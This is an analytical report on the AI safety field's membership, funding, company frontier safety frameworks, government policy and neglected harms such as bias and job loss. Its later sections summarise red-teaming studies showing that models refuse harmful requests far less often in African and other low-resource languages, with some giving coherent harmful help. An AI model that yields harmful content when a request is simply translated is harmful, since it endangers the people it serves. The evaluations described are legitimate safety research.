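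Far more people write safety papers than the 1,100 who work for safety organisations. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers were all about safety, broadly defined, and nearly nine in ten of them had written just one. Most were probably ordinary machine-learning researchers who tried a safety topic once. Critics' descriptions of effective altruists and longtermists fit the people at safety organisations much better than they fit these authors.

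In a 2024 online survey of about 125 alignment researchers, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. Most respondents were under 30, and only four described themselves as conservative. The survey recruited people through two online forums, so it may not represent researchers who avoid them.

Newcomers to the field are more balanced by gender. MATS, a fellowship that trains safety researchers in Berkeley, London and elsewhere, has mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and AISI, among others. It trained 446 people in four years, and about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. According to the counts in MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, women rose from 24% of applicants to 31% over four cohorts, and were 28% of those who passed selection in the latest one, in summer 2026. The numbers for most racial groups were too small to be useful.

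Those figures are no worse than those for AI research generally, since 81% of respondents to the UCL survey were men. If a shortage of women explains why safety papers neglect discrimination, we would expect other machine-learning papers to neglect it too. They seem to, since few papers at machine-learning conferences are about race.

MATS's selection process shows how a field can reproduce its agenda without anyone intending to. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. In the empirical research track, research skill made up 50% of the score, engineering and maths 35%, and soft skills 15%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was "distant" from the projects they applied for. An epidemiologist who scored nine out of ten for research would get 5.4, less than a computer science student with a six and directly relevant experience.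 This penalty is sensible if fellows have 12 weeks to produce something, but it makes it harder for outsiders to bring in new questions. MATS has other tracks, including policy, and added one for biosecurity in autumn 2026.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the field's ideas spread outside formal selection. It traces three core ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get advice from 80,000 Hours, and enter a competition to solve a problem that existing researchers chose. By the time she applied for a fellowship, she would have had far more reasons to think about deceptive AI than about appeals against welfare decisions.

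Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Neither account shows that safety is unusually closed. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately focused on one community, so their study can't show whether students entering AI ethics meet a wider range of ideas. Safety research is also no longer mainly the work of outsiders, with over a thousand papers a year appearing at academic conferences.

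### Who pays for it

The money is much more concentrated than the authorship. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives these estimates for the largest philanthropic funders.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
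| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders together | About $32 million | About $138 million |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, although that total counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Most of its funds come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Even funders that look independent can share a donor. Moskovitz, for example, is also paying for $29 million of the grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn is paying for the other $34 million.

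Few people decide where this money goes. Coefficient Giving's AI teams have 43 grant staff, which works out to about $23 million each this year. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for those teams, new hires would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year.

Some funding rules explicitly restrict which AI harms a project can address. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited people to start new safety organisations, and Manifund reports that it automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so no person would read a plan to audit welfare algorithms, however good it was.

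The same funder has also offered $10–30 million for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That equals 1–3% of what it expects to spend on AI safety this year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $8 million through a track called "Fairness", but we can't tell from the name whether any of that went to research on discrimination.

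### Does membership explain the agenda?

Who joins the field seems to affect what it studies. Among 719 applicants to two earlier MATS cohorts, interest in interpretability skewed most toward men and interest in governance skewed most toward women. Having more women in the field would probably lead to more governance research. But the field already studies governance, so this doesn't show that a different membership would lead it to start studying discrimination or job loss.

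Researchers may also choose problems they can score. Nearly all safety papers use automated metrics, and it is easier to measure how often a jailbreak works than whether a welfare office treats people fairly. Silva and Oduro's data on ethics papers support this explanation. At two of the leading machine-learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers were about privacy, much of which researchers can treat as a mathematical problem. Papers at the ethics conferences covered governance, participation and accountability. Even among people who study ethics, the choice of topic seems to vary a lot with the kind of conference.

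However, this can't explain the lack of papers on race. Researchers have had standard tests for racial bias for years, and Huang and colleagues used one to compare their two models. A safety team could easily report a number for bias if it wanted to.

Commercial need may also shape what safety researchers study. The share of safety papers about attacking, constraining or testing models rose from 18% in 2020 to 60% in 2025, by which time chatbots were on sale to the public. Only 34 safety papers appeared in 2020, so the starting figure is rough, but the change is large. Companies also pay for outside research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. But a chatbot that insults Black customers is a commercial problem too. If companies'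 needs set the agenda, one would expect more work on bias, unless companies leave it to teams that don't call it safety.

Grants can lead researchers who have never belonged to the safety community to study its topics. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* told staff about Schmidt Sciences grants of $300,000 to $1 million for detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models. A professor with no interest in longtermism might apply because her laboratory needs the money.

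There is also some evidence that funders' priorities differ from those of the wider community. In a 2024 survey of about 250 effective altruists, respondents rated global health and animal welfare among the most promising causes, but predicted that other effective altruists would favour AI and existential risk. Actual funding matched this mistaken prediction better than it matched respondents' own views. If that survey is representative, a few large donors explain the funding better than the beliefs of ordinary members do.

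Even so, the topics of conference papers don't closely match what funders pay for. According to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. Evaluations and audits are only about 5% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Part of the difference must come from the benchmark tracks that Silva and Oduro left out. The $28 million is also only about a sixth of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports for technical safety, security and training in 2024.

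The explanations overlap, since many funders belong to the community they fund and companies employ many of its mentors. The list of winners from Coefficient Giving's call for work on health and wellbeing, which closed in August 2026, should help separate them. If established safety researchers switch topics to win those grants, lack of money was holding them back, but if only newcomers apply, who belongs to the community matters more than funding.

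The influence of benchmarks would be easy to test. Someone could publish a good benchmark for medical translation errors in ten African languages and see whether safety teams start to report scores on it. To isolate the influence of companies' needs, researchers could compare the topics of papers by company staff with those of papers by university authors who take no industry money.

The most direct way to test whether who safety researchers are affects what they study would be an experiment. MATS, which had about 600 applicants in its final stage for 120 places, could reserve 20 places for qualified people from public health, law and social work, and choose among them by lottery. They would get the same stipend, computing budget and research support as everyone else, and could study any topic. If they still chose interpretability and jailbreaks, critics would need to explain the field's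 focus on those topics by something other than who its members are.

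## Which harms company policies and governments count as safety

If a narrow group's fears decide what counts as safety, that matters most in company safety policies and laws. A researcher who chooses a narrow topic doesn't commit anyone else to it, but a company's policy can hold back a product worth billions of dollars, and a law can hold back every company's products at once.

### How a frontier safety framework works

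In a frontier safety framework, a company names the abilities that could make its models dangerous and sets a threshold for each. It then decides which safeguards it needs before releasing a model that reaches a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this method to dangers including biological weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. The tests cover five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the model has reached the threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders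 make the final decision.

A higher threshold, "Critical", is for new kinds of threat, such as a model that helps an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI promises to halt development of such a model until it specifies safeguards strong enough for that level. OpenAI had no model at that level when it wrote this in April 2025, but results AISI published in December 2026 support a Critical rating for hacking in two newer models.

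The promises have loopholes. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that this adds little to the overall risk, OpenAI says so publicly, and OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following those recommendations on its own. Companies can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, one of which revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Even so, employees who want to delay a release can cite a written threshold.

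### Which harms are on the lists

The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. "Yes" means the company has defined a level of ability or a scenario that triggers safeguards.

| Harm or ability | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 | Meta, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
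| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under research | Yes | No |
| Hacking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scams on a very large scale | No | No | No | Yes, under hacking |
| Manipulation | No | Removed | Yes, provisionally | No |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under loss of control |
| AI that undermines human control | Yes | Mostly under research | Yes | Yes |
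| Discrimination | No | No | No | No |
| Job loss | No | No | No | No |

All four companies cover biological and chemical weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. None covers discrimination or job loss. The lists differ on other harms more than one would expect if a single narrow group had written them all.

OpenAI and Meta publish the criteria a harm must meet to be listed in their safety policies. Both require a plausible path from the model to a severe harm. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost without advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI adds that the ability behind the harm must be measurable. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier version of Meta's framework partly informed its criteria.

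Job loss passes more of these tests than one might expect. Americans earn more than $10 trillion a year in wages, so a 2% fall would cost workers over $200 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Software that replaces many kinds of office worker at once would also be new. But job loss fails the last test, because the layoffs would probably take years and governments could respond with benefits or retraining. It is also hard to measure in advance.

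Discrimination fits less well in a policy focused on harms that are new and can't be remedied. Employers rejected Black applicants long before they had software to do it, and courts can order compensation. Meta acknowledges that harms that unfold gradually or can be partly remedied may still be catastrophic, but leaves them to its other safety processes.

Requiring a harm to be new favours some people over others in practice, even though none of the criteria are based on who suffers the harm. An engineered plague would be new to nearly everyone, but a group that has faced discrimination for centuries can rarely show that a machine is doing something new to it.

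A company may leave a severe harm off its main list of harms. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to a list of research topics, partly because the necessary expertise is classified and the company can't fully study the threat.

Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes includes large financial losses from scams in which AI chooses the victims, gains their trust and moves the money. Fraud is a familiar harm, and each victim may lose only a few thousand dollars, but Meta adds the losses together and treats the lower cost of running such scams as new. A company could count discrimination the same way, by adding up the wages and loans that a biased model denies people.

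At least two companies include discrimination in their frontier frameworks. Silva and Oduro report that NVIDIA, which makes AI models as well as chips, covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee for mandatory review, though a review is weaker than a promise not to release a model. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, covers "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use", including discriminatory outcomes. Its customers may have pushed for this, because a business that uses a biased model to hire people can end up in court. These exceptions show that discrimination can fit into a frontier framework if a company wants to include it.

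### How persuasion left one list and joined another

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, CBRN weapons and the ability to act autonomously. In August 2024 the company rated its GPT-4o model "medium" for persuasion and "low" for everything else. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a medium risk. That rule could have blocked the release of a slightly more persuasive model.

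In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It said that the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. The company kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning, continued to investigate influence operations, and supported state bills on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. Fortune reports that experts were split on the update as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others objecting.

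Five months later Google added a category called "harmful manipulation". It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google told Axios that it had developed new tests, some with human participants.

Google and OpenAI don't seem to disagree much about the danger of manipulation. Google accepts that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can partly defend against it. OpenAI removed the category for similar reasons, while Google kept it and used this reasoning only to argue against very costly security measures. Google also calls its threshold "exploratory", so it may change a lot or disappear.

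Google may have had a legal reason for adding the category. That summer it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which uses the same term, "harmful manipulation", for a risk that companies must assess. Google presented the category as an extension of its own research, and both explanations could be true.

The law's influence on OpenAI is easier to see. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation again. OpenAI (2026) says the framework is meant to explain how the company's practices align with legal requirements, including California's law and the EU code.

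Manipulation came back in a weaker form, however. The new document defines three levels of danger for hacking, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable, because testing single answers would not catch a campaign made up of harmless-looking messages. But without defined levels, no result from a manipulation test can trigger stronger safeguards.

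The same laws lowered OpenAI's threshold for serious harm. The legal document sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the financial threshold in the company's own framework is at least a hundred times higher. The harm still has to come from a single incident, so a gradual loss of jobs wouldn't count, however large it became.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, then restored it in writing when regulators required it to. Public concern can't explain this sequence. False information was a leading worry among both Americans and AI researchers, so persuasion was a rare case in which both groups feared a harm that a company already tracked.

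### What companies do about the other harms

Companies reasonably reply to critics of these lists that a frontier framework is only one of their safety documents. Anthropic says its policy covers the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, while its Usage Policy and research on societal impacts address other concerns. OpenAI points to its Model Spec and its studies of bias and emotional well-being. Companies also publish system cards, which are reports on new models that often include test results for bias and child safety.

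A harm's absence from a frontier framework can mean that a company treats it more strictly. Child safety is the companies' best example of this. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids sexual content involving minors whatever the user's purpose. A capability threshold would make no sense here, because no level of this ability is acceptable.

The reply works less well for bias. A landlord who tells a chatbot to reject tenants with foreign names breaks the rules companies usually set for customers, but he breaks no rule if he asks it to pick the most reliable tenants and doesn't notice that it rates applicants with foreign names lower. Only testing would reveal the problem, so it matters a lot whether companies test for bias and publish the results.

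In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 post-release evaluations. They looked for seven subjects: bias, unequal performance, sensitive content and cultural values, privacy, environmental impact, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They also interviewed developers.

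Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Academics, non-profits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. The companies' claim that someone deals with these harms elsewhere is therefore partly true, but much of the published work comes from outside the companies.

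A developer whose report leaves out bias may still have tested for it and kept the results private. The interviews suggest a less generous explanation, at least for information that only developers have, such as the sources of their training data. Developers often gave sharing this information low priority unless disclosure helped sell the product or satisfied a regulator. This fits Cohere, whose customers have reason to care about discrimination, and OpenAI, which restored coverage of manipulation to meet legal requirements.

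Outside testing also comes late. If a university team finds in June that a model released in March gives worse medical advice in Hausa, clinics may already have been using it for three months. The company might fix the problem, but it never promised to delay a release over such a finding. If the model might have helped someone build a biological weapon, the company would have had to consider a delay before anyone outside could use it.

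These safeguards don't cover job loss either. The labour category in Reuel and colleagues' study covers the people who help build AI, not those it replaces. Anthropic publishes research on how people use its models at work, which may help governments prepare for job losses. But a usage policy against job loss would have to forbid customers from saving money on staff, which is one of the main reasons they buy the product.

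### Britain drops "safety" from a name

In February 2025 the British government narrowed the work of its AI institute, although governments could address harms that companies leave out and have less reason to fear losing customers. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's original plans in 2023 had included AI's effects on society.

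The change brought the institute's work closer to some everyday fears. The institute and the Home Office would jointly run a new team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and sexual images of children. British pensioners are far more likely to encounter a voice-cloning scam than a nerve agent. Bias, however, clearly became a lower priority.

Security agencies and the government's economic plans seem to have driven the decision more than public opinion did. Kyle announced it at the Munich Security Conference and gave defence and cybersecurity bodies a larger part in the work. He also presented the decision as a way to help the economy grow, and the government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day. Days earlier, at the Paris AI summit, US Vice President JD Vance had attacked what he saw as excessive worry about safety. The United States renamed its own institute in June 2025,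 replacing "safety" with "standards and innovation".

British voters had given no obvious sign of wanting this. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey a few months earlier, most people were concerned about AI that assesses welfare claims, though they might not have wanted a security institute to deal with the problem.

The government could answer that Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection, but they don't have the institute's access to unreleased models or its large team of AI researchers. An equality regulator that suspects a new model of bias will usually have to wait until the public can use the model to test it.

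### Europe's required risks

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable models, and the law's definition includes risks to fundamental rights. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but it is a simple way for companies to show they are following the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta, whose framework is one of those that don't list manipulation, refused.

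Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, and the code suggests many to consider, including discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and threats to economic security. A company that decides its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination can skip the full assessment of that risk, but it can't skip the one for biological weapons on the same grounds.

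METR's (2025) template for companies defines systemic risk broadly enough to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. But its four primary categories are the ones the code requires, and only one of them, manipulation, has much to do with rights.

Researchers did much to shape this list. The European Commission appointed independent experts, among them Bengio, to draft the code, and around a thousand companies, academics and campaigners could comment. But company frameworks also served as a foundation for the EU's rules, and for the laws in California and New York, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Lawmakers thus adopted weapons, hacking and loss of control from company policies, and companies added manipulation to their policies after it appeared in law.

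Members of the European Parliament wanted the code to impose more duties. Fortune reports that they objected to a draft that made testing for disinformation voluntary. As elected politicians, they had the best claim of anyone involved to represent the public, though probably few of their voters had heard of the code.

The EU can make the companies' reply more convincingly, because another part of the same law deals with discrimination. AI systems that select job applicants, score people's credit or decide on welfare benefits count as "high-risk", so their makers have to check the data for bias and allow for human oversight. These rules would do more for a market trader in Lisbon than any frontier framework. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but it didn't propose delaying the duty to assess catastrophic risks.

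### New Delhi and Geneva

The subject of international AI summits has changed with the host. According to Wiaterek and colleagues, the 2023 Bletchley Park summit focused on the dangers of the most capable models, while the Paris summit of February 2025 celebrated investment and treated regulation as a possible obstacle. A summit in Kigali, Rwanda, later that year produced an African declaration on AI that stressed development and gave less attention to systemic risk.

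In the Kigali declaration, African leaders mainly sought access to AI technology. Governments in poorer countries therefore won't necessarily speak up about the harms that safety teams neglect. The leaders may have represented their citizens fairly well, since Nigerians were the most optimistic of the 15 populations in the Public First poll. But the declaration may still have offered little to people harmed by AI, such as a market trader who was denied a loan because of a credit-scoring model.

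At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, AI companies agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, under which they would share data on how people use their models and develop tests of how well the models work in many languages. The commitments contain no threshold that would stop a release, but a language test could catch errors like the mistranslated prescriptions that Orembo describes.

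Research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America used the summit to launch the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) covers the launch, where Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, announced its first projects:

- tests for AI in many languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in a database of incidents
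- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, including for effects on the labour market
- a study of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

The speakers' examples were quite unlike those in a company framework. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that a local phrase for "waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water". A chatbot that relied on the literal meaning could miss that a woman is in labour. Chenai Chair, who directs an African language project, worried that a farming assistant with a male voice might provoke violence against women in some households. The translation problem is easy to test for, but confirming the risk of violence might take months of interviews, and such violence could turn out to be rare.

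Researchers and civil society groups founded the network with support from the Indian government. Abhishek Singh, who helps to lead India's national AI programme, was concerned that developers mostly test their models in English, while India has 22 official languages. He and Aneja didn't need a poll to see the problem, and one might not have helped, since few Indians told Pew that they were mainly concerned about AI.

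The network can't compel companies to do anything. Amir Banifatemi, an executive at the technology firm Cognizant, told the meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Aneja's project on government purchasing might create one. If health ministries in ten countries refused to buy any chatbot that failed a test in their main languages, developers would have a commercial reason to pass it. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton raised the problem of how much it would cost to repeat careful local tests across thousands of languages. Chair's organisation works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages.

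Balaraman Ravindran, whose centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras helped to found the network, pointed out that similar networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the United Nations, and urged them to coordinate. Otherwise, several groups could each write a test for Swahili while nobody writes one for Tigrinya.

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. The agenda, which the General Assembly had set a year earlier, is wider than any company's. It covers safety, human rights, unequal access to AI, and the technology's social, economic, cultural and linguistic effects, but excludes military uses.

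Governments left out of earlier talks had the most to gain from this forum. The hosts at Bletchley Park had chosen whom to invite, and a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, took part in none of seven leading initiatives on AI governance. At the New Delhi launch, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, described AI's global north as "two countries and a few companies", which would put most of Europe in much the same position as Kenya.

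The dialogue covers a wide range of harms and includes many participants, but it cannot require governments or companies to act. The United States, home to all four companies in the table, told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected international control of AI. If a Kenyan delegate described a mistranslated prescription in Geneva, a developer in California could still release the same model without testing it in the language involved. Orembo also argues that international efforts still concentrate on models and overlook the institutions that use them.

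## What a narrow agenda leaves unprotected

A narrow safety agenda does harm only if nobody else covers what it leaves out. Critics of the safety field's narrowness therefore need to identify a real loss and show that no one else would have prevented it. Researchers have measured failures of safety tools in languages other than English and in African American English. Job loss is a harder case, because it isn't obvious what a safety researcher could do about it.

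### Safety training outside English

Companies mostly use English examples to train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and the training carries over to some languages much better than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which a leading model's safeguards failed for 79% of unsafe requests in languages with little training data, compared with under 1% in English.

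The gap between English and other widely spoken languages is now small. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 on how well they refused harmful requests in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Company filters blocked every request to two of the models, so their perfect scores can't be used to compare languages. The other 12 averaged only about 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English alone.

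Models do worse in African languages, though how much worse varies. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested models in ten of these languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. They used one AI model to write scenarios set in the relevant countries, and native speakers checked the scenarios and translations. Another AI model scored the answers out of 100 for safety and language quality. The table gives the average scores for four of the models.

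| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language, English | Language, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The scoring model belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna and may have inflated its scores, but probably did so in English as well, so Luna's two-point gap is more reliable than the scores themselves. Llama's gap is 44 points. Gemma and Llama are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and developers build small ones like Llama into cheap products for African users. A person who can pay for the best model may therefore be about as safe in Yoruba as in English, but someone using a free app is less safe in Yoruba.

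### What a failed refusal looks like

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, once in English and once in Somali. The table shows how many requests the models refused, how many they helped with, and how many they answered incoherently, off-topic or in the wrong language.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Helped in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
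|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

Treating every missing refusal as dangerous help greatly exaggerates the danger. Llama's refusals fell by 93 points, but it gave harmful help only 12 times. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for the same Llama model, which gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages, or about 9%.

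The models' nonsensical answers are useless to ordinary users as well as to criminals. Dahir also asked the models 50 harmless questions in Somali. Llama gave a helpful answer to one and Gemma to 16. These models can barely write Somali, which explains much of the apparent safety gap.

Gemma, the strongest of the four models at Somali, wrote the only coherent harmful answers, nine in all. If developers make a model fluent in Somali before they train it to refuse harmful requests in Somali, it could do more damage than one that writes incoherently. The average gap in refusals was 73 points for requests about CBRN weapons, much the same as for most other subjects, so people who prioritize preventing catastrophes also have reason to want safety training in more languages.

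Commercial models can also fail. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35–55% in four West African languages. But the test had only 14 prompts, so one changed answer moves the rate by about seven points.

### How little research covers other languages

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers. For 2024, it counted 118 safety papers that dealt only with English and 35 that covered any other language. About half of the English-only papers didn't name the language they studied.

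Tests that do cover other languages often concentrate on well-resourced ones. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) found that seven of 27 safety benchmarks focused on languages with few digital resources, compared with nine of ten benchmarks for general ability. They chose the ability benchmarks partly as models of good practice, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. Still, seven of 27 is low for a collection meant to cover languages other than English. Reviews of the research can also hide the problem. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticizes earlier reviews for grouping African languages together as "low-resource", as if Wolof and Amharic had the same problems.

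Government safety institutes have done some of this work. Institutes and official bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Britain and elsewhere jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety in the nine languages other than English was within about 10–15% of the English level. Protection was weakest against attempts to trick the models. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, only about half of the answers from at least one model were acceptable. Privacy protection was worse in English than in other languages.

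So the institutes accept that safety in Swahili is part of their job, but their tests covered crime, privacy, copyright and resistance to attack, not mistranslated prescriptions.

Developers could have avoided much of the gap. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran controlled training experiments with data in 12 European languages. Refusal training in English alone didn't make a model safe in the other languages, while training in several languages could improve safety without making the model worse at general knowledge. Azime and colleagues built small filters for African languages that perform about as well as models up to 30 times their size. A company that wants to protect Hausa speakers mainly needs examples in Hausa and people who can check them.

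### Filters that penalise African American English

A shortage of data explains a lot about Somali, but it can't fully explain why content filters penalise African American English, a variety of the language developers know best. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if the tweets were in African American English. Some of those tweets may really have been offensive, so this ratio isn't an error rate. But people labelling tweets marked fewer as offensive when the researchers told them what dialect the writer probably spoke, so some of the labels that filters learn from must be mistakes.

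In 2021, researchers tested four hate-speech detection systems on harmless sentences containing slurs that the insulted group has reclaimed, such as an affectionate use among Black friends. The systems wrongly classed roughly 60–82% of the sentences as hateful, and the two commercial services did worst. Harmless swearing caused almost no errors, probably because the systems' training data contained plenty of it.

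Alignment training can have a similar bias. It often relies on a reward model, which scores possible answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire and colleagues found that reward models were on average about 4% less accurate at predicting people's preferences for text in African American English than for the same text in mainstream white English. The models also frequently gave the African American English text lower scores. A bias this small matters little for one answer, but training uses so many scores that a consistent bias can change how the chatbot talks to everyone.

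Making a filter less sensitive isn't a good fix because, though it would block fewer harmless messages from Black users, it would also let through more of the abuse aimed at them. Meta's moderation has made both kinds of error. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* reports that Meta's algorithm wrongly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77% of the time in 2020, and that the company failed to catch hate speech during the war in Tigray.

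Newer filters haven't solved this. Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems, two of them current guard models, in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system was worse than a single native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so progress widened the gap between languages. Two of the three researchers work for a vendor, Tuteliq, which might benefit if people trust existing systems less. The researchers also didn't test African American English, so the dialect evidence is still mostly years old.

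Of all the neglected harms, safety filters' bias against nonstandard English is most clearly the responsibility of safety teams, because they build and train the filters. AI ethics researchers found the bias, but they can't retrain a company's filter. A borrower who suspects discrimination can complain to a regulator, but a teenager whose harmless question is refused by a chatbot because of how she phrased it may never know what went wrong. She will probably rephrase it in standard English.

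### Is job loss a safety problem?

Job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's American survey, but none of Silva and Oduro's 19 safety research topics is about work. They put labour under ethics instead, and found only 58 papers on it out of 69,290. Some of the 58 may be about people who label data for AI companies, since the category also covers that subject. Even if all 58 were counted as safety research, very little of that research would be about work.

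In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that the AI safety field concentrates on harmful content, manipulation and threats such as bioweapons, and so overlooks how AI will change people's livelihoods. They expect AI to worsen income inequality, and they accuse leading developers of profiting from other people's work while keeping their own systems closed. They want support for workers who have to change jobs, international copyright rules that make developers pay for the work they train on, and global AI governance that favours workers.

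The usual reply is that these harms are a matter of economic policy, since parliaments write copyright law and labour ministries pay for retraining. The remedies Hazra and colleagues propose support this reply, because almost all need legislation rather than research on models.

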